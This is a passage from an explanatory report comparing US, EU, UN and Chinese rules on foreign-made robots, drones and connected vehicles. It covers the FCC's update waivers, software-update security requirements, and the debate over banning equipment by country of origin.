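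The ban nearly stopped security fixes. A maker can normally alter an authorised device through a procedure called a permissive change. Class I changes, which do not worsen the characteristics the FCC approved, generally require no filing. For Class II changes, the maker must submit test results. Software updates can fall into either class. Since December 2025, however, FCC rules have excluded listed equipment from this procedure, even if the FCC authorised it before listing it.

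Those rules would have left known flaws unfixed in robots already in use. For example, Unitree released its fix for the G1 EDU humanoid on 1 September, five weeks after the ban and five days after the flaws became public. Under the ordinary rules, the company apparently could not have sent that fix to authorised robots in the United States.

The FCC therefore issued a waiver on the day of the ban. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) lets authorised robots receive "software and firmware updates that mitigate harm to U.S. consumers" until at least 1 January 2029. These include security fixes and updates that keep a device working with other systems.

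Drone owners had to wait longer, because the FCC listed foreign drones on 22 December 2025 but did not issue its first update waiver until 21 January. For those 30 days, its rules barred even security fixes. In May it extended the drone waiver to 2029. Tom's Hardware's *FCC reverses course, allows software updates for foreign-made drones and routers* describes how rules meant to tighten control of risky equipment could make the equipment already in use less secure.

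It is less clear whether the robot waiver covers updates that add new abilities. Teaching an authorised humanoid to cook, for example, would not obviously reduce harm to consumers. But FCC authorisation mainly concerns radio emissions, and a Class I change generally needs no filing, so the FCC would probably never see the new control model. The waiver also does not require makers to protect their signing keys or release updates in stages.

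The waiver also lets a foreign maker keep sending software to every authorised robot it has sold in the United States, which is the access that worried the security agencies. Blocking these updates would protect owners from a hostile maker but expose them to anyone who found a flaw, because the maker could no longer fix it.

The FCC's waiver expires in 2029. If the FCC doesn't extend it, a robot bought in 2028 could lose its security updates within a year of purchase.

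Changes to hardware need separate permission. In October 2026 the FCC allowed them for an already authorised robot for the first time, the law firm Wiley reported in *Covered List Roundup*. The waiver went to Intel for foreign-made factory robots, according to TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside*. The FCC had not yet settled permanent rules for older equipment. Until it does, a foreign maker that wants to add an independent safety controller or a write-protect switch to an authorised robot may also need a waiver. The ban could therefore delay some physical protections that would make a hijacked robot less dangerous.

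### How the drone and car rules differ

The December 2025 drone listing was the first to cover a whole type of product instead of products from named companies, according to Mondaq's *In Unexpected, First-of-its-Kind Action, FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Uncrewed Aircraft Systems*. The law firm Pillsbury reported that the agencies behind the listing cited security at the football World Cup and the Olympics.

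Like the robot ban, the drone ban stops new foreign models but lets people use the old ones. It also covers important drone components and their software, whereas the robot ban does not cover motors or batteries sold separately. But it has more exceptions. Toy drones are exempt, and drones that are on a Defense Department list of cleared products or pass the Buy American test are exempt until 2028. By 9 September 2026, 18 companies had conditional approvals for drones or drone equipment, but DJI, the largest maker of civilian drones, did not. The ban had drawn its first challenges by March, according to Wiley's *FCC Drone Ban Update Roundup* (2026).

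For cars, by contrast, the US Commerce Department restricts only technology with links to China or Russia. Its connected vehicle rule, completed in January 2025, bars software with such links from model year 2027 if it runs a car's outside connections or automated driving. The ban extends to connectivity hardware from model year 2030. Carmakers can keep older code of Chinese or Russian origin if no company linked to those countries maintains or alters it after 17 March 2026.

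The Commerce rule addresses the danger of remote control more directly than the robot ban does. To control robots remotely, a hostile government needs influence over whoever writes or signs their software, and the Commerce rule covers that influence. The robot ban instead depends on where a company built the robot and what its parts cost. A Chinese-owned company could in principle manufacture robots in the United States, pass the ban's test and keep writing their software in China, while a Swedish robot with Swedish software would fail. The Department of War does consider where the software comes from, but only when a company applies for approval.

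Neither American rule seems to cover heavy vehicles. The Commerce rule applies only to vehicles up to 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), and the robot ban excludes connected vehicles of any weight. A city bus like the one Ruter tested in Norway would be outside both. Sidley notes that Commerce plans to deal with commercial vehicles separately.

Neither the drone listing nor the car rule affects most machines already in use. Someone who drives a car from an earlier model year with Chinese software can keep driving it and installing its updates.

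### Rules that apply whatever the origin

Two UN regulations set the most detailed requirements for vehicle updates. The EU has required new vehicle types to meet them since July 2022, and all new vehicles since July 2024. Japan and several other countries also apply them. The United States does not apply them and lets carmakers certify their own vehicles.

Under Regulation 155, before an authority approves a vehicle, the carmaker must show that it has a system for finding and managing cybersecurity risks from design until the vehicle goes out of use. The system must cover risks from the carmaker's servers and from suppliers. The carmaker must also watch for attacks on vehicles it has sold.

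Regulation 156 requires carmakers to protect software updates from tampering, record which vehicles received which version, and tell owners what each update does. If an update fails, the vehicle must return to its earlier software or go into a safe state. If installing an update during a journey could be dangerous, the carmaker must prevent anyone from driving the vehicle during installation.

The same regulation gives authorities some control over new abilities. A carmaker must check whether each update would change anything the authority approved, such as steering or braking, and if so, must get a new or extended approval. No comparable rule requires a robot maker to get permission before sending a new control model to a humanoid.

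**The EU's Cyber Resilience Act** sets security requirements for most products with digital parts, including connected robots and many drones. Cars are exempt because they have their own rules. From 11 December 2027, makers must design products securely, sell them without known exploitable flaws, and supply security updates for at least five years in most cases. Products should normally install these updates automatically, but users must be able to refuse or postpone them.

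One part of the act has applied since 11 September 2026. It requires a maker to send authorities a first warning within 24 hours of learning that an attacker is exploiting a flaw in its product, even if the product was sold before the act. The rule might not have made SharkNinja act faster on the flaw in its vacuum cleaners, because there was no public evidence that criminals had used it.

**The EU's Machinery Regulation**, which applies from 20 January 2027, comes closest to the hardware limits that RAND proposes. It requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable attacks without making the machine dangerous. Makers must protect the software that safety depends on, and machines must keep a record of changes to it. Where relevant, autonomous mobile machines must let a human supervisor stop them remotely or move them to a safe position. The regulation limits the supervisor's remote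 control to starting, stopping and making the machine safe.

It applies to new machines, and to older ones if someone modifies them substantially. A software change can count as a substantial modification if it creates a new danger or increases an existing one, and whoever makes such a change takes on the duties of a manufacturer. A factory that updated an old robot arm's software so that it could do riskier work might therefore have to reassess the arm's safety. Household appliances mostly come under other EU laws.

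**China** has two mandatory standards for vehicles, one on cybersecurity and one on software updates. They have applied to new types of vehicle since January 2026 and will apply to existing types from January 2028. In February 2025, the industry ministry and the market regulator told carmakers to file updates with the government before sending them out, and not to use updates to hide defects. Filing gives officials a chance to object before an update reaches millions of cars. It also shows the government carmakers' plans in detail, which may worry foreign buyers of Chinese cars.

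These rules should prevent many of the failures that researchers have found in household robots, such as shared passwords and servers that do not check who owns a machine. They protect much less against a manufacturer that intends harm.

### Arguments over bans by origin

Supporters of the robot ban think waiting would make foreign robots much harder to remove. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots* compares them with foreign telecoms equipment, which became deeply embedded in communications networks before the government acted. This is a good reason to act while few humanoids are in use, but a weaker reason to ban robot vacuum cleaners, which are already common.

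The foundation openly describes the ban as industrial policy as well, since it gives American makers a protected market. In *What They Are Saying* (2026), the FCC's collection of supportive statements, Boston Dynamics praised the ban as the first effective federal measure for the domestic robot industry. Rush Doshi of the Council on Foreign Relations thought the earlier drone listing had helped American drone makers and this one could do the same for robots. Companies that gain from less competition have an interest in the policy, but they may still be right about the security risk.

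Critics object to the ban's cost and breadth. *8 Experts Weigh In On The FCC Foreign Robot Ban* (Koetsier, 2026) cites research by the robot software company OpenMind suggesting that the price of one robot could triple from $50,000 to $150,000. The research firm IDC forecasts that the ban will cut the number of humanoids sold in the United States by 41% in 2027 and 58% in 2030, and reduce revenue by over $6 billion. Samuel Reeves, who runs FORT Robotics, thinks the ban needlessly hurts allies. Brad Porter of the robot maker Cobot called it "a sensible first step" but warned that protecting an industry does not make it a leader.

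The price forecast seems high for the next few years, because customers can still buy authorised Chinese models. If fewer robots reach American homes and factories, as IDC's forecast implies, an attacker or an AI will have fewer to capture. But if most of them come from two or three protected companies, each company's update service will reach a larger share of the robots.

Chinese humanoid makers have little to lose at first because they still sell most of their robots in China. Makers of vacuum cleaners have more at stake. In early August, Chinese companies were still working out how the ban would affect future products (Chen, 2026, *FCC robot restrictions cast uncertainty over Unitree and China's consumer robotics exports*). The Associated Press expected the ban to test relations with Beijing before a meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping planned for September (BNN Bloomberg, 2026,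 *U.S. bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security*).

A company's country of origin is a poor guide to how well it writes software. Gavin Kenneally, the head of the American company Ghost Robotics, supports the ban and told Koetsier that spyware on Chinese robots in the United States is "an active fact". But in 2025 Spain's cybersecurity agency listed three flaws in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, none of which had a known fix at the time. The largest exposed fleet, the Shark vacuum cleaners, also came from an American brand.

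Origin is a better guide to which government can put pressure on a maker. A security test cannot show what a company would do if its government ordered it to misuse its update service during a war, but a rule about ownership and control can at least take that risk into account. Such a rule would need to cover both the company that holds the signing keys and the one that supplies the AI, wherever the robot's parts come from. It would not stop American companies or the US government from misusing American robots.

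Security rules and limits on suppliers therefore deal with different dangers, and a country could use both. The table compares what the main rules cover.

| Rule | Machines already in use | New models | Security of updates | Physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US robot ban | Stay in use; waiver allows repairs until at least 2029 | Barred if foreign-produced, unless approved | No requirements | None |
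| US drone listing | Stay in use; waiver allows repairs until at least 2029 | Barred if foreign-produced, with several exceptions | No requirements | None |
| US connected-vehicle rule | Mostly unaffected | Bars Chinese and Russian links: software from model year 2027, hardware from 2030 | Limits who may supply the software, not how they protect it | None |
| UN Regulations 155 and 156 | Cover later updates to vehicles approved under them | Required in the EU and some other countries | Detailed requirements | Safe state if an update fails |
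| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers must report exploited flaws | Full requirements from December 2027 | Secure design and years of repairs | None |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Only after a substantial modification | From January 2027 | Protects and records safety software | Safety requirements, including remote stops for some machines |
| China's vehicle rules | Makers must file updates | New types since January 2026; existing types from January 2028 | Technical standard and government supervision | No general limits on speed or force |
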